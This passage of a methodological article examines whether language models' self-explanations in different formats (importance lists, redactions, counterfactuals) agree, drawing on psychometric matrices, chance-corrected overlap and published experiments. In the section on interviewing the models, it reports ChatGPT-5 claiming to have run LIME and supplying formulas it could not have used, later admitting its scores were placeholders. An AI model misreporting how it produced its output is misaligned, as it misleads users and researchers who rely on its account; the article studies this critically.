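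In the arithmetic, "trait" covers anything that moves the scores for one topic together across formats. That would include a stock assumption about acting words if all three formats relied on it.

### How unreliable scores hide agreement

Random error pulls correlations towards zero, so two formats can seem to disagree when they are merely unreliable. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

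observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

"True" here means only that the correlation is free of random error. Suppose two formats have reliabilities of .5 and .6. Even if they measured the same thing, so that the true correlation was 1, the observed correlation would be about √(.5 × .6) = .55. A researcher who found .50 might conclude that the formats agree only moderately, although .50 is about 91% of the maximum these reliabilities allow.

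Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two formats' reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation. For acting, the correlation between importance and redaction rises from .70 to .70 / √(.80 × .78) = .89, and the correlation between importance and counterfactual rises from .45 to .45 / √(.80 × .75) = .58. Unreliability therefore explains very little of the gap between .70 and .45 in the invented study. If the counterfactual's reliability had been .35, the .45 would have risen to .85, nearly closing the gap.

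Campbell and Fiske advise reading every validity value alongside the reliabilities of the two measures, because an unreliable measure can make another one look biased. If the redaction scores were very noisy, their correlations with the importance scores would shrink, but the .30 correlation between the two importance scores would not, so the importance format would seem to have more method bias than it does. According to Schmitt and Stults's *Methodology Review*, critics suggested around 1970 that researchers correct the whole matrix for this effect.

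The correction does not remove shared method bias. The .89 still includes whatever importance and redaction have in common as methods, and the correction has magnified that along with everything else.

### Why the split into trait and method is so hard to estimate

Other shares fit the matrix as well as those in the table above. Suppose the influence of acting words and the influence of plot words correlate at .25 instead of being unrelated, because some reviews are full of strong opinions about everything.

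| | Traits unrelated | Traits correlated at .25 |
|---|---|---|
| Trait share, importance and redaction | .45 | .60 |
| Method share, importance and redaction | .30 | .15 |
| Trait share, counterfactual | .20 | .27 |
| Method share, counterfactual | .30 | .23 |
| Correlation of method parts, importance with redaction | .83 | .67 |
| Correlation of method parts, either one with counterfactual | .50 | .27 |

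Both columns produce the same fifteen correlations. For example, the second column gives .60 + (.67 × .15) = .70 for the correlation between importance and redaction on the same trait. But method bias accounts for 30% of the variation in importance scores in the first column and 15% in the second. No amount of extra data on the same six measures would show which column is right.

Campbell and Fiske noticed the same ambiguity in a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. One analyst attributed 61% of the systematic variation to a general factor common to all the scores. This factor could have been real competence, perhaps from workshop experience, or skill at multiple-choice tests, since both kinds of question were multiple choice. Campbell and Fiske concluded that no one could interpret the factor without adding methods that differed more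 and traits that were more independent.

Later researchers tried to estimate the parts with confirmatory factor analysis, in which software searches for the hidden traits and methods that best reproduce the observed correlations. In the invented study, this cannot give a unique answer because there are sixteen unknowns for only fifteen correlations: six trait weights, six method weights, one correlation between the traits and three between the methods. A third trait would give 36 correlations for 24 unknowns, which is more than enough by this count.

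The matrix often isn't enough to separate validity from method bias. *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions* explains that the model still has no unique solution if all the scores that depend on the same trait or method do so equally strongly. In that case, moving a fixed amount from every method part to every trait part leaves all the correlations unchanged. The two columns above differ in almost exactly this way.

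Real measures are rarely that uniform, but Oberski (2019), in *Rank-deficiencies in a reduced information latent variable model*, shows that estimates can also go wrong when measures are nearly uniform, even if the model is correct. The software adjusts its estimates step by step to improve the fit. In that case, some combinations of changes hardly affect the fit, so the search may never settle on an answer, or small chance variations in the data may push the estimates a long way. Some estimates end up impossible, such as a negative amount of variation. Forbidding impossible estimates only biases the others, which Oberski compares to pressing down on an air mattress without opening the valve. In the survey design that Oberski studied, however, the estimated correlations between traits were unaffected.

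Researchers have proposed simpler models, such as ones that assume the methods are unrelated or leave out one method. Oberski notes that each remedy either doesn't fully estimate method bias or requires information that researchers may not have. Marsh's earlier review, *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, found that alternative versions of the model tended to hide signs of the problem without fixing it.

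The right choice also depends on the kind of methods a study uses. Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart (2015), in *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*, distinguish interchangeable methods, such as students picked at random to rate a professor, from structurally different ones, such as a person's own report and a parent's. For structurally different methods, they recommend choosing one as a reference and describing the others by how they differ from it. In their simulations, models that gave every such method its own factor more often produced an unstable factor, and standard fit measures often failed to show that the model was wrong.

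Rewordings of a request are close to interchangeable methods, since a researcher could draw them from an endless supply, while the three formats are structurally different methods. If a researcher made the counterfactual format the reference, "trait" would mean whatever counterfactuals measure, and the other formats would look biased wherever they differed from it. Choosing a reference makes the estimates more stable, but it assumes the researcher already knows which format to trust.

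### Testing the criteria without splitting the scores

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, propose returning to the original criteria and updating how researchers apply them. Their method does not divide each score into trait and method parts, so it avoids the problem of finding a unique division.

The researcher first measures every combination of trait and method with several questions. A factor model then estimates what the questions for each combination have in common. The correlations between these estimates replace the raw correlations, which removes random error much as the attenuation formula does. Unlike the models that split each score, this model rarely fails to reach a solution. The researcher then tests each criterion formally by calculating the difference between the relevant correlations and its margin of error. Marsh and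 colleagues count five criteria because they add a comparison of the average correlation between traits across methods.

The demonstration uses survey and test data from 18,047 eighth-grade students in Australia, Hong Kong, Slovenia and the United States. The traits include academic self-concept (how good students think they are at a subject) and several kinds of motivation. Five school subjects take the place of methods. Self-concept in mathematics correlated at .51 with self-concept in physics and at .35 with extrinsic motivation in mathematics, the wish to do well for some further benefit. The .16 gap is almost the same as the counterfactual's margin in the invented matrix, but with about 90 times as many cases its standard error is only .015, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

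The result was closer when averaged over all traits and subjects. Correlations for the same trait in different subjects averaged .43, which was .28 higher than the average for correlations that shared neither trait nor subject, but only .04 higher than the average for different traits in the same subject.

Marsh and colleagues also argue that the second dimension of a matrix can be worth studying in its own right. School subjects are one example, and treating them as the traits changes the gap from .16 to −.16. The same could apply to explanation formats. An overly inclusive word list is bias to someone who wants to know what influenced a verdict, but it may be the finding for a developer who studies how models write explanations.

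A study of self-explanations could use rewordings as the several questions. Marsh and colleagues recommend at least three per combination and more than 200 cases, so the invented study would need a third wording and a few more reviews. The corrected correlations would still include any bias the formats share, which the researcher would have to judge from the pattern of correlations, as Campbell and Fiske did.

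### The matrix nobody seems to have filled in

No published study appears to have completed a multitrait-multimethod matrix for self-explanations, although *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) computes one for model personality. Existing work on self-explanations resembles the psychology of the 1950s, when Campbell and Fiske found few full matrices and many partial ones, most often with one trait measured by two methods or several traits measured by one method. They considered the partial matrices misleading because a correlation from the validity diagonal means little without the rest of the matrix.

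*Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves? A Study of LLM-Generated Self-Explanations* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) provides part of a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The researchers asked models which words determined the sentiment of a film review and compared the answers with the results of two outside methods, occlusion and LIME. Both are perturbation methods, which estimate influence by changing the input many times and recording the model's answers. The comparison covers one kind of explanation and doesn't treat influences such as acting and plot as separate traits.

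*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) comes nearer, because it includes both extracted words and counterfactuals. It finds that self-explanations do not generally correlate with methods that calculate influence from a model's internal numbers, and suggests that their different formats may partly explain this. A full matrix could test that explanation. If format were the cause, scores for acting and plot should correlate noticeably more closely when they come from the same method than when they come from different methods. If the self-explanations did not measure influence, the methods should show little agreement on the same trait, even after allowing for format effects and unreliability.

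The work would be modest. Three formats, three wordings and a little over 200 reviews come to about 1,800 explanations per model, and each explanation yields a score for every trait. The harder part would be deciding which words in each review are about the acting and which are about the plot.

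## Can faithful explanations in different formats disagree?

Two explanations in different formats can differ even when both are correct, because the user makes a different request in each format and the model may be answering two different questions. The invented matrix treated the three formats as three ways to measure one trait. Under that assumption, a low correlation between two formats means that at least one of them measures the trait badly.

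### Necessary words and sufficient changes

Under the prompts that Madsen and colleagues used, a list or a redaction should show what the decision needed, while a counterfactual should show a change that is enough to reverse it. A feature of the input is necessary for a decision if changing that feature alone could change the decision. A change is sufficient to reverse a decision if nothing else has to change with it. These sound like two descriptions of the same thing, but Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, give a simple model for which they lead to different explanations. The model takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if this score is at least 0.5:

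score = (0.45 × first number) + (0.1 × second number)

If both numbers are 1, the score is 0.55 and the answer is "yes". An importance explanation should rank the first number far above the second, because it contributes 0.45 of the 0.55. A counterfactual could lower the first number to 0.88 or the second to 0.49, since either change takes the score just below 0.5. A counterfactual that changes only the second number is completely faithful, even though that number contributes much less to the score.

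### A decision that needs several words

The same thing can happen with text. Suppose a model reads a passage like the artificial ones in bAbI-1: "John went to the hallway. Mary moved to the bathroom." When asked where John is, the model answers "hallway". Assume that it answers with the last place the passage gives for John, or with "unknown" when a word it needs is missing.

| Explanation | Text the model reads next | New answer |
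|---|---|---|
| Importance: "John" | [REDACTED] went to the hallway. Mary moved to the bathroom. | unknown |
| Redaction: "hallway" | John went to the [REDACTED]. Mary moved to the bathroom. | unknown |
| Counterfactual: "Mary" becomes "John" | John went to the hallway. John moved to the bathroom. | bathroom |

All three explanations pass the self-consistency check, but each identifies a different word. The answer depended on the name, the place and the fact that the second sentence was about someone else, so changing any one of these is enough to change the answer. A list with both "John" and "hallway" would give the user more information than "John" alone, but either explanation would pass the check.

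### A decision with words to spare

Now suppose the review is "The acting was superb and the script was brilliant", and the model calls a review positive if it contains at least one word of strong praise and no clear overall complaint. Removing either "superb" or "brilliant" alone changes nothing, because the other word is still there. A list therefore fails if it contains only one of them but passes if it contains both.

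A counterfactual that replaces words has to replace both, for instance with "dreadful" and "clumsy", so it matches the two-word list perfectly. But the model could instead add "Even so, I hated this film" at the end, which would reverse the verdict without changing any of the original words. The same faithful list can therefore agree completely with one faithful counterfactual and not at all with another.

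Even when explanations all take the form of important words, more than one can be correct. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) show this in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* with models whose rules they wrote themselves, so they know exactly how each decision was made. One model gives a review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. It gives "The movie was good, it was actually nice" a score of 0.7.

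One correct explanation is "nice" alone, because it is enough to produce the 0.7. Another gives each word a Shapley value, its average contribution over every order of adding the words. "Nice" adds 0.7 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes after "good", which averages 0.4. "Good" adds 0.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after "nice", which averages 0.3. So "good" is either irrelevant or nearly as important as "nice", depending on whether the user wants to know what produced this score or what the model would have used if "nice" were missing.

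*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a similar problem for counterfactuals, which it divides into necessary and sufficient reasons. It finds that necessary reasons may not exist, whereas sufficient reasons always exist but can be numerous.

### When explanations have to share a word

Some pairs of explanations cannot both be right if they have nothing in common. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, compare two kinds of explanation for models that they can express in formal logic. A "why" explanation is a smallest set of features that guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. A "why not" explanation is a smallest set of features whose values could be changed to get a different decision. ("Smallest" here means that no feature can be left out.)

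The theorem implies that every "why" explanation shares at least one feature with every "why not" explanation of the same decision. If they had no features in common, someone could change every feature in the "why not" explanation while leaving those in the "why" explanation alone. The decision would then have to both change and stay the same, which is impossible.

In the example about John, suppose that only the names and places can vary. The "why" explanation is "John", "hallway" and "Mary" together, since changing any of them could change the answer. Each of the three explanations in the table identifies one of these words, as the theorem requires. But the theorem does not require "why not" explanations to overlap with each other. Importance lists and redactions, as Madsen and colleagues request them, are closer to "why not" explanations than to "why" explanations, because they identify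 words whose removal changes the decision. So an importance list and a counterfactual can both be right even if they have no words in common.

The theorem also assumes a fixed set of features, so it does not directly cover a counterfactual that adds a sentence. One way around this is to treat each gap between words as a feature that is currently empty. Guaranteeing a positive verdict on the review would then require both keeping "superb" and leaving the gap at the end empty.

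### Putting the formats on a common scale

To measure how much the formats agree, a researcher needs to express all the explanations in the same form. The simplest form is the set of words that an explanation picks out from the original text. An importance list is already such a set. For a redaction, software can line up the redacted copy with the original and record which words are missing.

Counterfactuals are harder to convert into a set of words. Kalyvas and colleagues align the original text with the rewrite using the fewest possible replacements, deletions and insertions. The replaced and deleted words can go directly into the set. Teofili and colleagues likewise reduce a counterfactual to the fields or words it changes. Reducing a counterfactual this way loses some information. Changing "superb" to "dreadful" produces the same set as changing it to "tolerable", although the two changes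 imply different things about where the model's decision boundary lies.

Added words are awkward to compare because they correspond to nothing in the original. Kalyvas and colleagues count an insertion as a match if it falls inside a passage that people have marked as evidence. That makes sense for passages but not for a list of single words. A researcher could assign each insertion to the word next to it, so that adding "hardly" before "superb" would count as a change to "superb". But then adding "Even so, I hated this film" to the end of the review would count as a change to "brilliant", because that is the review's last word. It is probably better to report such additions separately, as counterfactuals that can't be compared with a list.

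The size of the edit also matters. A counterfactual that rewrites the whole review changes every word the model could have listed as evidence, and Mayne and colleagues found that models often make far larger changes than they need to. Kalyvas and colleagues therefore measure the share of edits that match the evidence, rather than the share of the evidence that the model edited, so a model can't improve its score by editing everything.

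A single counterfactual is also only one of many that might have worked. Mothilal and colleagues generate several for each input and score each feature by how many of them change it. A researcher could do the same with self-explanations, for example by asking the model for eight counterfactuals. In the review with two words of praise, "superb" would score four out of eight if four counterfactuals replaced it and the other four added a complaint instead. This score is easier to compare with importance scores than a single counterfactual is, but it also depends on how varied the model's counterfactuals are.

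### How much overlap is luck?

Two explanations of a short text will share words even if the model picks the words at random. Suppose the model picks four words for an importance list and four for a counterfactual, and three are the same.

| | 6-word review | 100-word review |
|---|---|---|
| Words in common | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Average number in common by luck | 2.67 (67%) | 0.16 (4%) |
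| Chance of at least 3 in common by luck | 60% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Overlap corrected for chance | 0.25 | 0.74 |

The 75% overlap tells us almost nothing for the short review but is very strong evidence of a connection for the long one. Two sets of words picked at random would share, on average, the product of their sizes divided by the number of words in the text, which for the short review is (4 × 4) / 6 = 2.67 words.

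The last row uses an index that Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, developed for a similar problem. Researchers who choose variables for a statistical model want to know whether they would choose the same ones again from slightly different data. For two sets of the same size, the index is:

corrected overlap = (number in common − number expected by luck) / (size of each set − number expected by luck)

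It is 1 for identical sets and about 0 on average for random ones. According to *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021), Kuncheva regards an average above 0.5 as high.

Correcting for chance can make a large difference. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares several measures on all 16,384 possible pairs of sets drawn from seven features. The only measure without the correction gave very different results from all the others. The correction also matters for Teofili and colleagues' records, since nine of their ten datasets have only three to eight fields.

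This version of Kuncheva's index only compares sets of equal size, but explanations in different formats often pick different numbers of words. Nogueira and Brown (2016), in *Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection*, find that the ordinary correlation coefficient has all the properties they want from such a measure. To calculate it, the researcher gives each word a 1 if an explanation picks it and a 0 if not, then correlates the two explanations' scores. For sets of equal size, the result is the same as Kuncheva's index.

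But unequal sizes still limit how high the correlation can go. If a list contains four words of a 100-word review and the counterfactual changes one of those four, the correlation is only 0.49. To agree better with that list, the counterfactual would have to change more words, which the model was instructed to avoid.

All these corrections assume that every word is equally likely to be picked by chance, but a competent model will rarely pick "the" or "of" from a film review. If only eight words in the 100-word review express an opinion, and the model chooses at random among those, two sets of four will share two words on average. The corrected overlap for three shared words then falls from 0.74 to 0.50. The choice of which words count as candidates can therefore change the result a great deal.

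### The disagreement problem

Researchers have studied disagreement between algorithms that explain a model from outside for longer than disagreement between a model's self-explanations. Neely and colleagues reported it in 2021, and Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, made it widely known under that name. They interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such algorithms, and 21 said they had often seen different algorithms give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Most of the 25 considered two explanations to disagree if the top features, their order or the direction of their effects differed. Almost none cared whether the scores matched, because the algorithms calculate them on different scales.

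Krishna and colleagues then compared six algorithms on tables, news articles and images. For a news classifier, they took the 11 highest-ranked words from each algorithm, about a quarter of the words in an average text. Most pairs of algorithms gave the same word the same rank less than 10% of the time, although two closely related algorithms shared 61% of their top words.

Some of the agreement on tabular data was probably due to chance. One dataset describes criminal defendants with only seven features, and the comparison covered the top five. Any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three, and two random lists share 71% of their features on average.

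Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. People often chose an algorithm for its theory or because it was newer (33%), or because its explanation fitted their intuition better (32%). Choosing by intuition favours the more plausible explanation, which need not be the more faithful one. The study reports that 86% either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve disagreements, but this figure covers only the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

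These algorithms all produce importance scores. Mothilal and colleagues had earlier compared importance scores with counterfactuals, which is closer to comparing self-explanation formats. On a dataset of loan applicants with 20 features, they used LIME to rank the features and an algorithm called DiCE to generate varied counterfactuals. DiCE changed the same two features most often for 98% of the applicants they tested, but LIME ranked those features only 13th and 18th. This disagreement is less serious than it seems, because DiCE deliberately looks for different ways to reverse a decision and so tends to use features that contributed little.

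Later work suggests that much of the disagreement among importance algorithms has a similar cause. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained networks on artificial data for which they knew the true effect of every feature. They attribute the disagreement mainly to the baseline, the input an algorithm compares against. For example, if a feature adds its value directly to the prediction, and that value is 2, which is also the feature's average, its effect is 2 against a baseline of zero but 0 against a baseline of the average. Both answers are correct, but the feature would rank very differently under each.

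When the data was suitably prepared, most of the algorithms' scores closely tracked the true effects, but some did not, so the disagreement cannot all come from the algorithms answering different questions. The artificial data also had no interactions between features, whereas words in a sentence interact constantly. Disagreement can even arise within one algorithm. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) describes how importance scores shift when a researcher changes what replaces the hidden part of the input.

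### When disagreement proves an error

Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a disagreement between two importance algorithms is informative about the model only to the extent that the algorithms share the same choices, such as the baseline. Their survey does not cover counterfactuals, but the same reasoning applies more strongly to explanation formats, because different formats answer different questions. A low correlation between lists and counterfactuals in a multitrait-multimethod matrix could mean either that one format is unfaithful or that each accurately measures a different trait, and the correlation alone cannot show which.

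Disagreement is more informative when a researcher requests explanations that could contradict each other. For example, the researcher could ask the model which words would keep its verdict on a review positive however the rest of the text changed. If it answers "superb", but its own counterfactual reverses the verdict while keeping that word, the claim is false. Ignatiev and colleagues need a complete logical description of a model to prove that a set of words guarantees a decision, and nobody has one for a large language model. But a single counterexample is enough to disprove such a claim, and the model may supply it in another format.

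## How far do the formats agree in practice?

Two explanations in different formats can disagree without either being wrong, so we shouldn't expect perfect agreement. The most detailed measurements come from Teofili and colleagues, who asked three models whether two database records describe the same thing. They collected importance and counterfactual explanations of each answer, but no redactions.

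### Three models, ten datasets and one response

The models were ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model. Seven of the ten datasets are public collections of records about products, beers and restaurants. Because the models may have seen these during training, the researchers had a different model invent two more, about fictional books and fictional car parts. The tenth, FakER, is a stress test in which each record has 105 text fields, with typos and abbreviations added on purpose.

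Each model received three prompts. One asked for an answer and explanations, one also asked the model to reason step by step, and one included ten worked examples with explanations. The researchers asked for explanations of whole fields, such as a product's title or price, and of single words.

The model returned its answer, importance scores and counterfactual in that order in one response, so it could write the counterfactual by changing the field it had just scored highest. The separate sessions that Madsen and colleagues used would have prevented this. The agreement that Teofili and colleagues measured is therefore probably higher than it would be if the model had written each explanation in a separate session.

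### Does each format agree with itself?

Random error lowers every correlation, so an unstable explanation can't agree closely with anything else. It therefore helps to know how consistent each format is when the prompt changes or when the model explains single words instead of whole fields.

Teofili and colleagues compared rankings based on importance scores using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of fields that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They compared counterfactuals using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. The table gives the range of averages over the ten datasets.

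| Comparison | ChatGPT-5 | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance rankings under two prompts (tau) | 0.61 to 0.66 | 0.31 to 0.37 | 0.29 to 0.66 |
| Counterfactuals under two prompts (cosine) | 0.71 to 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.75 |
| Importance rankings, fields against words (tau) | 0.07 to 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.09 |
| Counterfactuals, fields against words (cosine) | 0.33 to 0.60 | 0.33 to 0.50 | 0.24 to 0.46 |

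A tau of 0.63 means that two of ChatGPT-5's rankings put about four-fifths of the pairs of fields in the same order. Claude's rankings agreed on about two-thirds of the pairs, and random rankings would agree on about half. The three prompts differ in more than wording, and each makes the model decide again, so these numbers don't measure reliability alone. Still, just adding worked examples to the prompt can noticeably change the model's account of which fields mattered.

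The counterfactuals seem more stable, but cosine similarity overstates their stability. Each counterfactual is a complete pair of records, and the model may have copied most of it unchanged. If two counterfactuals each change a different word of the same eight-word text, they still share six words, which gives a cosine of 0.75 if every word counts equally. Teofili and colleagues gave more weight to rarer words, which probably reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

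The comparison between fields and words gives the weakest result. To get a ranking of fields from the word scores, the researchers averaged the scores of the words in each field. The resulting ranking had almost nothing to do with the one the model gave when it scored whole fields. (The paper prints even lower averages, from 0.02 to 0.09, which don't match its own results for the individual datasets. Either set is close to zero.)

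Averaging may explain part of this. If a ten-word title contains one decisive model number that scores 0.9 and nine irrelevant words that score 0, the title averages 0.09. A one-word price with a score of 0.2 would then rank above it, even if the model had correctly scored the title as the more important field. Importance scores from a perturbation method also agreed only modestly after the same conversion, which suggests that the models are not the only cause of the low agreement.

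These results are hard to explain under either account of why explanations agree. A model should favour the same fields whether it scores fields or words, both if it reports its real reasons and if it relies on a fixed assumption about which fields usually matter. The importance scores may not closely follow either the model's real reasons or such an assumption.

### Do importance scores match the counterfactual?

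Teofili and colleagues used two formulas to compare the two formats. A "feature" is a field or a word, depending on which the model was asked about, and the researcher chooses the number k.

score share = total importance of the changed features / total importance of all features

top-k overlap = number of changed features among the k most important / number of changed features

Their camera example shows how the two measures can differ. An importance explanation gives 0.7 to the model field "Nikon D750", 0.6 to "Nikon D850", 0.2 to the sensor field "Full-frame CMOS" and 0.01 to "CMOS". Suppose the counterfactual changes only "Nikon D850", to make it match the other record. The top-2 overlap is 1, but the score share is 0.6 / 1.51 = 0.40, because making the two model fields match requires changing only one of them and the other keeps its importance. A counterfactual that changed all four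 fields would be less informative, yet the score share would rise to 1, while the top-2 overlap would fall to 0.5.

The next table gives the average results. CERTA is a perturbation method that several of the same researchers developed earlier. Its row covers all three models.

| Source of both explanations | Score share, fields | Top-k overlap, fields | Score share, words | Top-k overlap, words |
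|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5, as labelled | 0.72 to 0.78 | 0.32 to 0.37 | 0.21 to 0.25 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Claude, as labelled | 0.28 to 0.43 | 0.14 to 0.36 | 0.03 to 0.13 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Llama | 0.06 to 0.34 | 0.01 to 0.45 | 0.05 to 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| CERTA | 0.45 to 0.50 | 0.53 to 0.76 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 0.06 to 0.10 |

The rows for ChatGPT-5 and Claude are marked "as labelled" because the paper's chart and text contradict each other. The chart gives ChatGPT-5 the highest score shares, but the text describes low agreement for ChatGPT-5 and higher agreement for Claude. According to the text, worked examples also improved Claude's agreement on fields and reduced ChatGPT-5's, but in the chart Claude's score share falls from 0.43 to 0.28 and ChatGPT-5's rises from 0.73 to 0.78. Swapping the two names in either the chart or the text would remove both contradictions. An earlier draft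 had the same problem, and it is unclear from the published version whether the chart or the text is right.

Chance could account for part of even the high numbers, because Teofili and colleagues did not correct for it and most of the datasets have records with few fields. A pair of records with three fields each has six fields in total, so a counterfactual that changes two of them at random gets an average score share of 0.33. In FakER, which has 210 fields per pair, changing two at random would get an average of 0.01. Some of the sharp fall in agreement from fields to words therefore comes from having more features to choose from.

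Top-k overlap also has a chance level, equal to k divided by the number of features. The paper does not give k for this comparison, but elsewhere in the study the researchers selected half of the fields, or five words. If they used the same numbers here, fields picked at random would have scored 0.50, higher than any of the self-explanation averages for fields. Words picked at random would have scored roughly 0.08, so neither the self-explanations nor CERTA clearly did better than chance on single words.

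Llama's lowest averages for fields, 0.01 and 0.02, are below what random choice would give for any k. Poor self-knowledge alone wouldn't produce averages that low. Llama may have systematically changed the fields it had scored lowest, or the software that compared the two explanations may have misread its output.

The recurring fields would make discriminant validity easy to check, although the study does not do so. A researcher could compare the importance scores for one pair of cameras with the counterfactual for a different pair. If the overlap stayed just as high, the agreement would reflect a general habit, such as always scoring the title highest and always editing it in the counterfactual, and would not be evidence about either decision.

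### How the perturbation methods compare

When the model predicts that two records do not match, CERTA finds a third record that the model predicts does match the second. It then copies values from the third record into the first, field by field, until the prediction flips, and repeats this with other records. CERTA rates a field as important if flips usually involved changing it. Its counterfactual is the set of changes that most reliably caused a flip. Both explanations come from the same experiments, so their agreement isn't independent either.

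Teofili and colleagues also used LEMON and MINUN. LEMON hides or replaces features many times and fits a simple formula to the model's answers. MINUN looks for a short series of word edits that flips the answer.

To test importance scores, they removed the top-scoring 10% of features, then 20%, up to 90%, and measured the model's accuracy after each removal with the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect performance. The removal score is the area under the resulting curve. A lower score is better because accuracy should fall quickly when the important features are removed. They tested counterfactuals by flip rate.

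| Source | Removal score, fields | Removal score, words | Flip rate, fields | Flip rate, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explanations | 0.15 to 0.32 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 71% to 83% | 62% to 78% |
| CERTA | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.04 | 100% | 100% |
| LEMON | 0.07 to 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.09 | not applicable | not applicable |
| MINUN | not applicable | not applicable | 84% to 91% | 81% to 90% |

The perturbation methods did better in every comparison, and the differences were statistically significant, but these methods also had a large advantage. CERTA keeps changing the record until the answer flips, while a model that explains itself gets one attempt and no chance to test it. CERTA's perfect flip rate therefore mostly shows that its search works. The paper also reports identical flip rates on fields for ChatGPT-5 and Llama, for every dataset and prompt, which is almost certainly a copying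 error.

Despite that error, the study suggests that more agreement between formats does not mean better explanations. In the chart, one of the two stronger models has roughly twice the score share of the other. But their average removal scores on fields are very similar (0.15 to 0.24 for ChatGPT-5 and 0.18 to 0.23 for Claude), so it doesn't matter here which label is right. Teofili and colleagues also conclude that closer alignment does not necessarily make explanations more effective. However, this comparison involves only two models, and it doesn't show whether agreement about a particular decision makes the explanation of that decision more likely to be faithful.

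The self-explanations did contain useful information. Teofili and colleagues built a hybrid method, Ellmer, that collects importance explanations under all three prompts, keeps the features that most often rank among the top ones, and runs a perturbation method on those features only. When the features are single words, it starts with five and adds more only if their importance scores are too low. When Ellmer used CERTA, removal scores on words were only 0.05 to 0.06, and the flip rate was still 100%. Ellmer processed between a tenth and a hundredth as much text as the full perturbation methods.

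So the words that the model repeatedly named usually included some that could change its answer. That fits the real-influence account, but a model could also guess such words sensibly, just as a person who compares cameras would suggest starting with the model number. To separate the two accounts, the researchers could have run Ellmer on five words chosen by a person or a different language model and checked whether it did worse.

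A further result fits the common-guess account better. When Claude's original answer was correct, its removal scores were better by 0.47 with the plain prompt and by 0.48 with step-by-step reasoning. General knowledge about which fields matter should describe a sensible decision fairly well, but it would miss the unusual causes that mistakes are more likely to have. Teofili and colleagues suggest that models might be rationalising their answers after the fact. However, the gap shrank to 0.09 when the prompt included worked examples, and the other two models showed almost no gap under any prompt.

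Earlier research had found a smaller difference in faithfulness between self-explanations and perturbation methods. In a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, ChatGPT's importance explanations did about as well as occlusion and LIME on faithfulness tests, even though they differed greatly from both on measures of agreement. The different explanations may have been equally faithful, but the tests may also have been too imprecise to rank them. ChatGPT's confidence scores were so coarse that removing one word often left them unchanged, and Huang and colleagues doubted that such tests suit models of this kind.

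### What the models answered when asked how they did it

Teofili and colleagues also interviewed the models, in an experiment that appears only in the earlier draft of their study. After a model had given its answer and both explanations, they asked it exactly how it had calculated the importance scores and constructed the counterfactual. They collected 20 responses from each model, half about fictional books and half about fictional car parts.

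Claude consistently described a rule of thumb inspired by LIME and added that it had not run LIME. It gave positive scores to fields where the two records differed and negative scores to fields where they agreed. The size of each score depended on how well that kind of field usually distinguishes one item from another. For the counterfactual, it described changing the highest-scoring conflicting field first and stopping once the answer would flip.

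ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and supplied the formulas. It can't have run LIME, which needs many answers, because it had produced only one response. In several interviews it admitted that its scores were placeholders or came from simple rules. Llama's descriptions of its method changed from one record to the next and included word similarity, word counts and assigning zero to everything.

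The researchers concluded that the models' inability to carry out a proper calculation was a root cause of their unreliable explanations. The interviews are weak evidence for this, because a model's description of how it produced an explanation is itself a self-explanation. A model also doesn't need to run LIME to be right about its reasons if it has more direct access to them.

Claude's description is interesting all the same, because scoring fields by how informative they usually are is very nearly the common-guess account. It also conflicts with the measurements. If Claude had really changed the highest-scoring conflicting field first, most of the fields it changed should have been among its most important ones. But top-k overlap on fields never averaged above 0.37 for either Claude or ChatGPT-5, which described a similar strategy. (The interviews covered only two of the ten datasets,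 so the strategy may have been more common there.)

Negative scores can also push the score share above 1. Suppose three fields score 0.6, 0.3 and −0.4, which add up to 0.5. A counterfactual that changes only the first field then has a share of 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. If Claude used negative scores in the main experiment, its average score share is hard to interpret.

### Does training in one format improve the others?

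If all three formats depend on one ability, improving a model's explanations in one format should improve them in the others. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) tested this on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, a family of models based on Llama 2. The tasks were judging the sentiment of tweets, deciding whether one sentence implies another, and sorting news headlines by topic.

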